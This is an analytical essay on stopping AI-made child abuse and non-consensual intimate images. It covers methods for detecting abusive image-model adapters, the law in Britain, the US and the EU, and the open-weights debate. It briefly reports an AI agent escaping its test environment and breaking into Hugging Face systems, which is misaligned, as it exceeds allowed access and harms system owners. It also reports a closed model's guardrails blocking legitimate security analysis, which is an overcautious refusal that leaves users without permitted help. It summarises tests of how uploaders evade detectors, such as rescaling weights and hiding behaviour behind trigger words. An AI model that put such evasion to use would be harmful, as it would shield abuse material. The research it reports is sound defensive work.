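AI Forensics could test for nudification with a picture of a woman who does not exist. But in the United States and several other countries, a site that suspects an adapter of producing CSAM cannot legally check by prompting it for such images, because even attempting to generate CSAM is illegal, whatever the reason and whether or not the attempt succeeds.

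The position paper by Kale and colleagues sets out who may do what. It mainly describes American law.

| | General public | AI developers and hosting sites | Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View or hold CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
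| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

A hotline can therefore help a company build a classifier for pictures, but it can't test an image generator for the company. The police can, but they may lack the money or technical skill, and they could hardly test every new upload. Lawmakers can create exceptions for authorised testers, though a site would still need a way to choose which of its many thousands of adapters the testers should check.

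Most sites rely on complaints to find these models. Some also compare uploads with a list of hashes of adapters that specialists have identified as made for CSAM. These are ordinary hashes, so they catch only exact copies. Compiling the list can require researchers to visit hidden websites devoted to child abuse, which exposes them to legal risk and traumatic material.

Adapters' descriptions are little help either. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site. Only 21 per cent came with a detailed record of their training. Another 45 per cent gave little more than the base model, the length of the training and a single trigger word, which activates what the adapter has learned. Uploaders can also falsify this information.

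### Measuring how a model reacts to noise

Two research groups have found ways to examine an adapter without generating a picture. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar and colleagues run the model but never complete an image. Their method, Gaussian probing, works because an adapter changes the calculations inside a model even without a prompt.

1. The program loads the adapter into its base model.
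2. It fills the grid with random noise, as for an ordinary picture, but supplies no prompt.
3. The model removes noise over 30 steps. At each step, the program records the numbers in a few of the network's inner layers.
4. The program leaves out the last component, which would turn the grid into a picture, and averages the recorded numbers over all the steps.
5. It repeats this with new noise, up to 512 times, and averages again.
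6. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is known, sorts the result into harmless, adult or CSAM.

If H(j, t) is the list of numbers recorded at step t after starting from noise sample j, the adapter's fingerprint is

Φ = (1 / mT) × the sum of H(j, t) over all m noise samples and T steps.

Averaging matters because the numbers from any one start depend partly on chance. The researchers chose not to search for noise that produced a stronger response, because the search might have led to noise that generates CSAM, and a court might have treated the search as an attempt to make some.

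The researchers took about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from Civitai. Authorised organisations held the CSAM adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them. The method detected all 126 CSAM adapters, of which 18 were for one base model, 34 for a second and 74 for a third, much larger one.

That is an impressive result from a small sample. If a method catches all 74 adapters of one kind, it could still miss up to 4 per cent of similar ones, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For the groups of 34 and 18, the limits are about 8 and 15 per cent respectively. These limits assume that the samples resemble what offenders upload. Outsiders can't judge that, because the researchers deliberately withheld the adapters' sources. The researchers also warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in real use.

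The method wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of the harmless adapters as CSAM for the two smaller base models. For the largest, it flagged 4.2 per cent, perhaps partly because security and computing limits allowed only four noise samples per adapter. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the adult adapters. Some of those may not be errors, since the adapters' makers could have used abuse images without saying so.

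The researchers tested whether uploaders could evade Gaussian probing by rescaling an adapter's weights. In a sample from Civitai, people who made adult adapters tended to train larger ones with stronger settings. A classifier that worked directly on the weights relied on this difference, so rescaling could mislead it. The researchers measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen adult adapter above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. When they put all the adapters on the same scale, the weight-based classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Rescaling did not work against Gaussian probing, but other methods of evasion might, and the researchers ask anyone who finds one to tell them privately before publishing it.

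### Reading an adapter without running it

Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, look only at the table of numbers that the adapter adds to each layer. They don't run the model.

In the simplest case, this table is the product of two lists. List a determines which inputs the adapter reacts to, and list w determines what it adds to the layer's output. If w is (3, 4) and a is (1, 2), the rows of the table are (3, 6) and (4, 8), and the adapter pushes the output along the line through (3, 4) whatever the input. Doubling the adapter's strength changes the rows to (6, 12) and (8, 16). Making it react to something else, with a equal to (2, 1), changes the original rows to (6, 3) and (8, 4). The line is the same in both cases, so an uploader can change an adapter's strength or its trigger word without changing this direction.

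Real adapters combine several such pushes, so the program calculates the strongest one in each layer (the leading left singular vector). For one common base model, it does this in 16 layers and joins the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier then learns which lists go with which subjects. The calculation needs only an ordinary processor.

The team tested this only on harmless adapters, training 957 of them on seven kinds of subject, including birds, landscapes and AI-generated faces. The 300 face adapters covered three age groups, and the method distinguished child, youth and adult with an average AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across all seven subjects, Gaussian probing did slightly better, at 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two methods raised the score to as much as 0.995, because each caught some cases that the other missed.

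A useful detector also has to avoid flagging irrelevant files. When the researchers applied the age detector to 627 adapters for birds, textures and other subjects, it never assigned an age group with more than 70 per cent confidence. It also stayed below that threshold on 100 adapters trained on people. The researchers count this in its favour, but it may equally be a warning, because a detector that can't tell the age of unfamiliar faces might overlook a real child. The result would be less worrying if each of those 100 adapters mixed people of different ages.

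Another of their tests supports the concern. A detector trained on birds from two photo collections scored 0.957. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, it scored only 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which was used for training. All the faces in the age test came from a single collection, so a detector would probably score below 0.993 on uploads from a site's users.

The method still worked well after simple tampering. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered the score only from 0.992 to 0.985. When the team made 60 adapters that hid what they had learned about age behind a trigger word, the average score fell to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for children. The researchers found two other evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and they withheld the details. They also examined only some parts of the model, so an adapter that alters other parts might escape detection.

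The largest gap is that detecting child-related content does not establish that an adapter produces CSAM. A harmless adapter for illustrating picture books should also register as child-related. A site would need a second detector for sexual content and would flag only the adapters that both detectors identify. Nobody has tested this combination on real CSAM adapters. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of check, but leaves the experiments for future work.

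### What a site could do now

A site could screen every new adapter before publishing it. Reading the weights takes little computing, so the site could do that first and use Gaussian probing as a second check on doubtful files. Probing an adapter with 512 noise samples takes 15,360 steps, about as much computing as making 512 pictures. Probing all 446,000 adapters that people trained on Civitai in 2024 would take about as much as making 228 million pictures. Sites might need much less computing in practice, since four samples were enough to find all 74 CSAM adapters for the largest model.

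False alarms are a harder problem than cost. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, and 100 of them are made for CSAM. A method that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 11 is correct. If it wrongly flags 4 per cent, there are about 4,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 41 is correct. A trained reviewer can check a flagged picture by looking at it, but nobody at the site is allowed to look at what a flagged adapter produces.

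The site therefore shouldn't treat a flag as proof of a crime. It could hold the file, examine the description, the sample pictures and the account's other uploads, and pass the strongest cases to the police, who can test them. Holding a hobbyist's file does little harm if the site gives an answer within a few days. Refusing thousands of harmless files without explanation would be much worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automatic filtering without clear rules and human oversight could become censorship.

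Sites could also tell each other which models they have removed. If the archive and Hugging Face had acted on Civitai's decisions, the 997 banned models that Wang and colleagues found would have been much harder to get. Sites could identify unaltered copies by sharing hashes. To identify altered copies, they would need a fingerprint that survives small changes, which the two new methods might provide.

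The same tools could help investigators. Police who seize a computer may find hundreds of adapters with meaningless names, and they could use a program that analyzes the weights to decide which to examine first. This could work even on adapters the owner never uploaded.

### What lies beyond a site's reach

Neither method can establish whether the person depicted consented. An adapter for an actress's face may be identical whether she commissioned it or a stalker made it. To address NCII of adults, a site has to either exclude real people altogether, as Civitai does, or ask uploaders to prove that the person agreed.

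Both methods also examine one adapter at a time. A user can combine two harmless adapters, or load one into a base model that somebody else has altered, and the site never checks the combination that makes the abuse possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only adapters trained directly on CSAM and left complete models for later research.

The archive in Wang and colleagues' study publishes no rules and no procedure for requesting a removal, so a better detector would make no difference there unless someone compelled the archive's owners to use it. A better detector also wouldn't stop offenders who exchange adapters privately or train their own.

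## What does the law demand of users, developers and hosts?

An archive that publishes no rules is unlikely to screen adapters unless the law requires it. Until recently, most of that law dealt with pictures and the people who make or share them. In 2025 and 2026, Britain and several American states extended it to the tools used to make them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with American law and lists the legal terms that depend on something nobody can yet measure reliably.

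### People who make, keep or share the pictures

In England and Wales it is a crime to make, possess or share AI-made CSAM, even if the child does not exist. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI pictures. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers cartoons and other pictures that don't look like photographs, and sets a different threshold for what the picture has to show.

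In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a purely synthetic picture is protected speech unless it is obscene or shows an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene depictions. To find a picture obscene, a court must decide that it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. As Mai and colleagues point out, nobody can judge these things from the image alone, so no classifier can determine whether a picture is obscene.

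Private possession is the most disputed issue. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed one charge in *United States v. Anderegg*, for possessing obscene AI-made pictures of minors, which the defendant had allegedly kept at home. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the possession of obscene material in one's home. The other charges went ahead, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The outcome of the appeal matters most for people who run open-weight models at home.

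The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to ban realistic images of children who do not exist. It lets them exempt a person who makes such an image only for private use, if he used no real abuse material and there is no risk that the image will spread. A user of an open-weight model could rarely be sure that he had used no real abuse material, since some models were trained on collections that contained abuse images. The European Commission proposed a stricter directive in 2024, and in 2026 the IWF urged the EU to act after the IWF's count of AI-made images rose again.

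For NCII of adults, countries differ mainly in whether making an image is a crime if nobody else sees it. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already an offence. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* made it an offence from 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A minister signed the regulations on 15 January, during the public anger over Grok.

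According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has banned "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic NCII since 19 May 2025, and almost every state also has criminal rules on deepfakes. The federal ban does not cover making or possessing such images. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own computer and shows it to nobody therefore commits a crime in London but not under the federal Act. A 2024 EU directive also focuses on publication, giving member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing a sexually explicit fake of someone, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

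All these NCII offences require the picture to show a real person. This is easy to prove if the offender edited a photograph, because the victim's face is still there. It is harder if a model generated the whole picture, since the law doesn't specify how close a likeness has to be. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six face-generating systems in which software matched some of each system's artificial faces to real people in its training data, but human reviewers disagreed with some of the matches. A suspect could claim that the woman in the picture is invented, and a similarity score alone would not disprove it.

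### Sites that show or carry the pictures

Since 19 May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required platforms to give people a way to report NCII. According to the FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, a platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that offer a forum for users' content, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 100 requests could cost a platform $5.3 million.

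The FTC (2026) advises platforms to make the request process easy to find and to let victims track their requests, for example with a report number. The agency says it is already investigating violations.

Britain's 48-hour rule came into force on 29 June 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a platform has to remove the reported picture and anything it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". The American rule covers only identical copies, so a cropped version might escape it. The British rule also applies to search engines. Neither rule does much to stop someone who keeps generating new fakes of the same woman, because each new picture may need a new report.

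A nudify site that sends each picture privately to the customer probably has no such duty in the United States, because it offers no forum. The duty also doesn't cover the models that make the pictures. A victim can use the Act to have a fake nude removed from an adapter's page on a hosting site, but not to have the adapter itself removed.

Reporting duties apply only to CSAM. American platforms must report it to NCMEC once they know of it. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* describes a newer duty in Britain, where certain platforms that let users share content must now register with the National Crime Agency, the police body for serious organised crime, and report the child abuse content they detect.

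More British rules may follow. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a government announcement of 16 November, describes "new laws" requiring platforms to remove users as soon as they share CSAM. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) calls them proposals from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, so they may not be binding yet. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue.

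### What regulators have done about X

Regulators could use many powers against X and xAI after Grok made sexualised edits to images of real people, but most of the cases are still under investigation.

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026, which could lead to the 10 per cent fine. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of global turnover. Neither had reached a decision when last reported. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland opened investigations in February into how the companies had used people's personal data.

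On 3 February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, as part of a criminal investigation that had begun with other complaints against X. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend. Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok's images by early March, about half of them involving suspected CSAM.

In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. This is a regulator's finding, not a court judgment. Japan had the weakest legal tools. Its government asked X for improvements and raised the possibility of formal guidance, but Japan's AI law has no penalties for ignoring that guidance.

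These authorities all dealt with a company that had an address, staff and revenue. People who run open-weight models at home are much harder to reach, which is one reason Britain has also made some tools illegal.

### People who make or supply the tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates separate offences for tools that make CSAM and tools that make fake intimate images of adults. In either offence, the tool can be a program, a file or an online service, so both could apply to an adapter.

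| | CSAM image generators | Generators of fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Making, adapting, supplying or offering |
| Test | The thing is "made or adapted for use for" creating CSAM, or helping to | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defences | The accused had no reason to suspect what it was, or received it unasked and did not keep it for long | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
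| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The offence for adult images is easier to prove in one respect, because a court can judge a nudify site's purpose by what a reasonable person would conclude from how the site presents itself, whatever its owner claims to have intended. Downloading such a tool is not an offence under this section, though using it on someone without consent is an offence under another. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on the new offence but is not itself law.

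The "all reasonable steps" defence gives developers a legal reason to install guardrails. The owner of a closed image editor could point to its checks on prompts and pictures, its bans and its tests. What counts as reasonable is much less clear for weights that anyone can alter. A court might expect a developer to filter the training data, and perhaps to test the model after fine-tuning, since both are possible before release. It would be strange to expect a safeguard that nobody can remove, because none exists. The developer needs the defence only if the prosecution first shows that it made or supplied the model for generating such images.

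Under both offences, a hosting site does not commit a crime by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. This is fair to a site that stores millions of files, but it gives the site no incentive to check them. A separate offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers people who run or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. It could apply to the administrator of an offenders' forum but hardly to a careless hosting site. That offence was not in force in August either.

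The Act also extends an older ban on manuals for child abusers to cover guides for making CSAM. Mai and colleagues describe such guides as already illegal to possess, but the section that adds them to the ban was also not yet in force in August.

American federal law has no offence aimed at the tools used to make these images, but some states have passed their own. Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or NCII. Tennessee bans tools designed to create CSAM, and the ban covers knowingly possessing them. Minnesota's law depends on what a service does, so a person who controls a website or program may not let users nudify an identifiable person, even if the program has other uses.

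The Texas wording looks the easiest to get around, since a seller could add a few harmless functions and argue that abuse was not the only aim. Minnesota's wording avoids that problem but exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. The ban clearly covers a website with an upload button, but it may not cover a general model that someone has to install and combine with an adapter. The law therefore covers the tools that schoolchildren use better than those that experienced offenders use.

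### The British route for testing

Britain is also creating a lawful way to test whether a model can produce CSAM, which developers and hosting sites otherwise cannot safely do. According to the government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows two kinds of test. A tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool for producing forbidden material, which a hosting site needs to know about a suspicious adapter. A tester may also check whether a tool could be used to produce it, which a developer needs to know before releasing a general model.

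The power to create this defence has been in force since 29 June 2026, but nobody can rely on the defence until ministers make detailed regulations, which Parliament must approve (*Delegated powers memorandum*, 2025). Mai and colleagues found in November that the scheme was not yet operating and that the United States had no equivalent.

The legal protection for testers may have a gap for open-weight models. A realistic test of such a model includes fine-tuning it, which might create an illegal tool. Ministers can provide a defence to the offence covering CSAM generators, but not to the one covering generators of fake intimate images, so a tester who adapted a model to produce fake nudes of adults would have to rely on a general defence for people acting to prevent crime.

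### When is a model "made for" abuse?

Most of these laws distinguish a tool made for abuse from a general-purpose tool that someone uses for abuse. Without this distinction, photo-editing software and nearly every large image generator could be illegal. But Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution in either country that had shown how to apply the distinction.

The easiest cases will be those with written evidence. If an adapter's page promises nudes of a named woman, or a seized computer contains its owner's prompts, a court can infer the purpose without examining any weights. Cases are harder when the file has a meaningless name and no history. Investigators can then try several ways of finding evidence in the model itself.

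Investigators can try to find out whether a model was trained on illegal pictures. Existing methods estimate whether a particular picture was in the training data, and they work best on small adapters trained on few pictures, as many abusive adapters are. But they don't consistently keep false positives low enough for a criminal court, and the investigator has to know which picture to look for.

Another is to measure what Mai and colleagues call propensity (how readily the model produces forbidden content) or uplift (how much it adds to what people could already do). The two measures can give different results. The invented figures below show the share of pictures that come out explicit when the prompt asks for an ordinary portrait.

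| Adapter | Without the adapter | With the adapter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pornography, used with a general model | 1% | 70% | 69 points |
| The same kind, used with a model already altered for pornography | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Trained on ordinary portraits of one woman | 1% | 1% | none |

The first adapter looks specialised by either measure. The second has a high propensity but adds little. The third scores close to zero on both measures, yet it is the one that lets a user put a particular woman's face into an explicit picture. A test for sexual content alone would clear it, although an offender may have trained it to make such pictures.

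None of these measurements proves what the maker intended. The first adapter's maker may produce lawful pornography about invented adults. Intent is much safer to infer when an adapter specialises in CSAM, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to build one. Methods that detect such adapters without generating a picture could therefore provide useful evidence, though courts would want to know their error rates on real cases. Two of Mai's co-authors, Heine and Suriyakumar, helped develop those methods.

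A court could avoid the question of purpose if it treated the weights themselves as an illegal image. Under guidance in both countries, data that someone can convert into a picture already counts as the picture, so offenders can't escape the law by storing pictures in a zip file. Unlike a zip file, though, a model mostly retains general patterns rather than exact copies. In one experiment described by Mai and colleagues, researchers examined 350,000 of the most often repeated pictures in a model's training data and recovered near copies of only 109, or 0.03 per cent. That is weak support for calling a general model a collection of its training pictures. The case might be stronger for an adapter trained on a handful of images, but nobody has studied this systematically.

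### One model, one adapter and one picture

Suppose a company publishes a general image model. A stranger trains an adapter on ordinary portraits of a nurse and uploads it to a hosting site, on a page that promises nudes of her. A third person downloads the model and the adapter, makes a fake nude of her at home and posts it on a social network. The nurse is an adult and has agreed to none of this. No court has decided such a case, so the table gives a likely reading of the law.

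| Step | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the model | Probably no offence | No offence |
| The stranger makes and uploads the adapter | Probably an offence | No offence aimed at tools |
| The site stores the adapter | No offence, if it didn't know and removes the file promptly once it does | No duty to remove the adapter |
| The user makes the picture at home | An offence | No offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
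| The user posts the picture | An offence | An offence |
| The social network displays it | Removal within 48 hours of a valid report | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |

The company is probably safe because a reasonable person would see its model as a tool for pictures of all kinds. That could change if it advertised the model for undressing people. The stranger's position depends heavily on what the page offers. If it offered only "portraits of a nurse", the same file would be much harder to call a nudify tool, and prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the stranger's messages. The user commits the clearest offence, but the police may never learn of it unless he posts the picture.

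If the person in the portraits were 15, making and keeping the picture would be crimes in both countries, because the picture would show an identifiable child. In Britain, once the offence on CSAM generators is in force, someone who knowingly downloaded an adapter made for such pictures could go to prison for up to five years, even if he never used it. The company's legal position would hardly change unless a court decided that it had made the model for that use.

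Investigators who seized the user's computer would find a general model and an adapter that draws a clothed woman. Perhaps neither counts as an illegal generator on its own, although together they produced the picture. Mai and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because the offences may have been written for a single file that can make abuse images by itself. The wording "facilitating the creation" may cover one component of several, but a court would still have to decide what that component was made for.

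### Lawsuits that try to make developers pay

Victims can sue a developer even if they cannot have it prosecuted. Most of the known cases concern xAI, and the claims below are allegations, not rulings.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She had said that users made sexualised fakes of her, including one from a photograph of her as a child. On 16 March three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California, alleging that a Grok user had turned their pictures into child sexual abuse images. They want damages and an order stopping Grok from producing such pictures. The city of Baltimore sued later that month under consumer protection law. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information.

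Some plaintiffs argue that Grok was defectively designed, like a car without working brakes. This argument suits a closed service well because the company ran the model, received each request and could have refused it. A court would not have to speculate about what a stranger later did with a copy.

A case against xAI has reportedly been extended to Stability AI, which would raise the harder question of how far a developer is responsible for models it has released to the public. A developer could argue that other people altered the model, chose the pictures and ignored the licence. Victims could reply that such misuse was predictable, and that the company could have filtered its training data first, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2. The model's release date might matter, since a developer releasing weights in 2026 knows far more about how people abuse them than one did in August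 2022.

If xAI wins its suit against a Grok user, the ruling could make users liable for what they request, but it would not decide whether xAI should have refused those requests. Only a company that keeps records of its users can easily bring such a case.

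## Is closing the weights worth what it costs?

Courts may eventually settle what a developer owes the victims of a model it released, but developers already have to decide whether to release their weights, and governments whether to let them. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse requests, watch for abuse and correct its mistakes, although xAI could do all of this with Grok and did little of it. Keeping weights private also has disadvantages, many of which affect people outside the company.

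### What people lose when weights stay closed

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the economic case for open weights. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signers argue that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They also expect more competition, lower prices and less dependence on a few suppliers. Some signers have a commercial interest in openness, because wider use of AI increases chip sales for companies like Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune.

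American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites an estimate that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and that switching to open models could have saved businesses and consumers $24.8 billion in 2025. But most of that money is probably spent on models that write text and code, so a rule that covered only picture and video generators would preserve nearly all of those savings.

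Research would suffer more directly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some safety research is impossible without the weights, and that nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after its owner retires it. Much of the work on preventing explicit images needs the weights. Researchers tested unlearning and resistance to retraining on Stable Diffusion because they could download, alter and attack it. If Stability AI had kept those weights private, there would be less abuse, but outsiders would know much less about how to prevent it.

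People who run a model themselves also keep their data on their own machines and decide what the model refuses. American Action Forum describes how an AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which also let it keep the sensitive data on its own machines. A police unit that wanted help sorting seized abuse images might well have the same trouble with a commercial service.

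Some adults want explicit pictures for lawful reasons. Kamachee and colleagues accept that sexual image generators can have consensual uses, and think some jurisdictions would probably protect even consensual nudification as free expression. If every good model were closed, a few AI companies and the payment firms that pressed Civitai to change its rules would decide which lawful pictures adults could make. The AI companies would also hold a record of what each customer asked for. Kapoor and colleagues object more generally to letting one owner decide what a model may do for everyone.

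Open weights give users less independence than their supporters hope for. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Many people therefore still depend on a few developers' choices, and often can't see the training data behind those choices.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

The signers of the July letter concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. The developer can no longer refuse a request, notice a pattern of abuse or take the model back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release.

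This makes waiting valuable in itself. Suppose a company offers a new image editor only as a service for six months and finds that people are using it to undress classmates. The public has gone without the weights for six months, but the company can still fix the model before releasing it. If it had published the weights on the first day, it could fix only the next version. However, a company that simply prefers to stay closed can always use this argument to justify waiting another six months.

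### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what was already possible without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement, as of January 2025, that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if every library has a book on the subject.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a series of questions. Who would misuse the model, and how? What can those people do already, and what defences exist? Is there evidence that open models make things worse? How easily could society adapt, and what does the answer assume? They applied these questions to seven earlier studies of different dangers, including biological weapons, disinformation and fraud. All but one left gaps, the exception being a 2023 analysis of CSAM by Thiel and colleagues.

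Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two dangers themselves and reached opposite results. One was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the answer may be different now.

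The other was NCII. People had long made fake nudes with photo-editing software, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. But users could train open models on a particular person's appearance, and once somebody shared the altered model, people without any skill could use it. Closed models had guardrails that their owners could enforce. Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk of open models "considerable" and thought it looked hard to defend against.

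The difference exists mainly because open weights help defenders so little against NCII. A bank can download a model that is good at finding security flaws and use it to protect itself, so wide access helps defenders as well as attackers. But a woman gains no protection from having the model someone used to make a fake nude image of her. Researchers can use open weights to develop better safeguards, but those help only future victims, and only if developers adopt them.

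So someone can doubt many warnings about open models and still accept this one. Stella Biderman, of the open-model research group EleutherAI, co-wrote both Kapoor and colleagues' paper and Kamachee and colleagues' study of video deepfakes. EleutherAI also signed the July letter. The signers don't mention sexual images, but they ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and sexual images are among the best demonstrated harms from open models.

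The US government came to a similar view in 2024. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, from its telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded that open models increase the risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both closed models and older tools. NTIA's *Public Safety* found the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain. Even so, NTIA recommended monitoring open models and restricting them later if the evidence called for it.

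Rules written for the most advanced AI can miss this harm. NTIA's report was about models with at least 10 billion weights, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people were already using to make CSAM, has 860 million. Some generators do pass that threshold, such as a version of the video generator Wan 2.1 with 14 billion. Tse and colleagues likewise reserve the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, and recommend only light checks for models well below that level. The outcomes they call unacceptable include cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation, but not sexual abuse imagery. Their approach makes sense for dangers that grow with general ability, but a small image generator can produce a convincing fake nude even if it fails at everything else.

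### Which comparison is fair?

The marginal risk of a release depends on what one compares it with. Suppose that 100 people in a town could make a convincing fake nude with photo-editing software, 1,000 could with existing AI models, and 1,050 could after a new release. A critic would be right to say that AI has added 950 potential offenders, and the developer would be right to say that its own model has added only 50.

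The developer's figure is the relevant one for its own decision, because it can't withdraw other companies' models. A government setting a rule for all future releases has to consider how small increases add up. If each release let 5 per cent more people make fakes than the one before, ten releases would raise the number by 63 per cent, even though none looked serious alone. Tse and colleagues warn of the same effect and advise developers to review the running total periodically.

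### Is restraint pointless once capable models are out?

Anyone can already download Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, so a developer that adds safeguards to its next model may only send offenders to a competitor. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that the safeguards inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles prevent a lot of harm, because many offenders are not very determined. They compare fake nudes with online piracy. One analysis they cite found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though people who want a pirated film can nearly always find one. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the first tool refuses. Kamachee and colleagues add that early products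 shape habits. If the best-known models refuse, making fake nudes remains a fringe activity, and courts can more easily recognise a deliberate attempt to get round a safeguard.

Piracy is a useful but imperfect comparison, because a film pirate can switch to a cheap legal copy, while a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. He can only give up or look harder for a way to make one, and piracy studies can't show how many boys would do each.

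Obstacles also reduce the number of offenders more than the number of pictures. In an invented example, 900 casual users make two fakes each and 100 persistent users make 50 each, 6,800 in total. An obstacle stops two thirds of the casual users but only a tenth of the persistent ones. Offenders fall by 61 per cent, from 1,000 to 390, but pictures fall by only 25 per cent, to 5,100. This would still be a major achievement, since each of the 600 casual users who gave up might have targeted a different person. But it would do much less to reduce the large collections that the IWF finds on offenders' forums.

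The value of restraint also changes as models age. For still pictures, offenders can already do serious harm with the old models, so a new image generator with excellent safeguards would change little unless it were much better. In that case, offenders would have to choose between the new model's quality and the old models' freedom from refusals.

Kamachee and colleagues compare AI video at the time of their study with still images in 2022, when convincing results were just becoming easy to make. They had seen a few explicit fake videos that they could not tell from real footage, but most were not that good. Each better video generator can therefore add more harm than another image generator would, so safeguards on the next few video releases matter more. The opportunity to limit harm this way is shrinking, because several capable video models are already available and will keep working.

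Developers who refuse to cooperate are the most serious difficulty. In November 2025, leading open-weight models of all kinds were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If one developer withholds its weights, another may soon release an equivalent model. Even a delay helps, though. If a new video model would lead to 200 more victims a month, withholding it for six months means 1,200 fewer victims in that time, even if a competitor then releases an equivalent. If the competitor does so after only a week, the benefit almost disappears.

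Governments could try to restrict models from foreign developers. Tech Policy Press published an argument for banning open-weight models that fail safety assessments. Its author accepts that the files would survive, but expects a ban to drive them underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. American law can reach both Hugging Face and the cloud companies whose computers people need to run very large models. But restricting cloud companies wouldn't stop people from using image generators, many of which run on a laptop or even a phone, as Kapoor and colleagues note. A ban could still remove a model from the main hosting sites and from businesses that sell access to it, which would help more against nudify tools than against experienced offenders.

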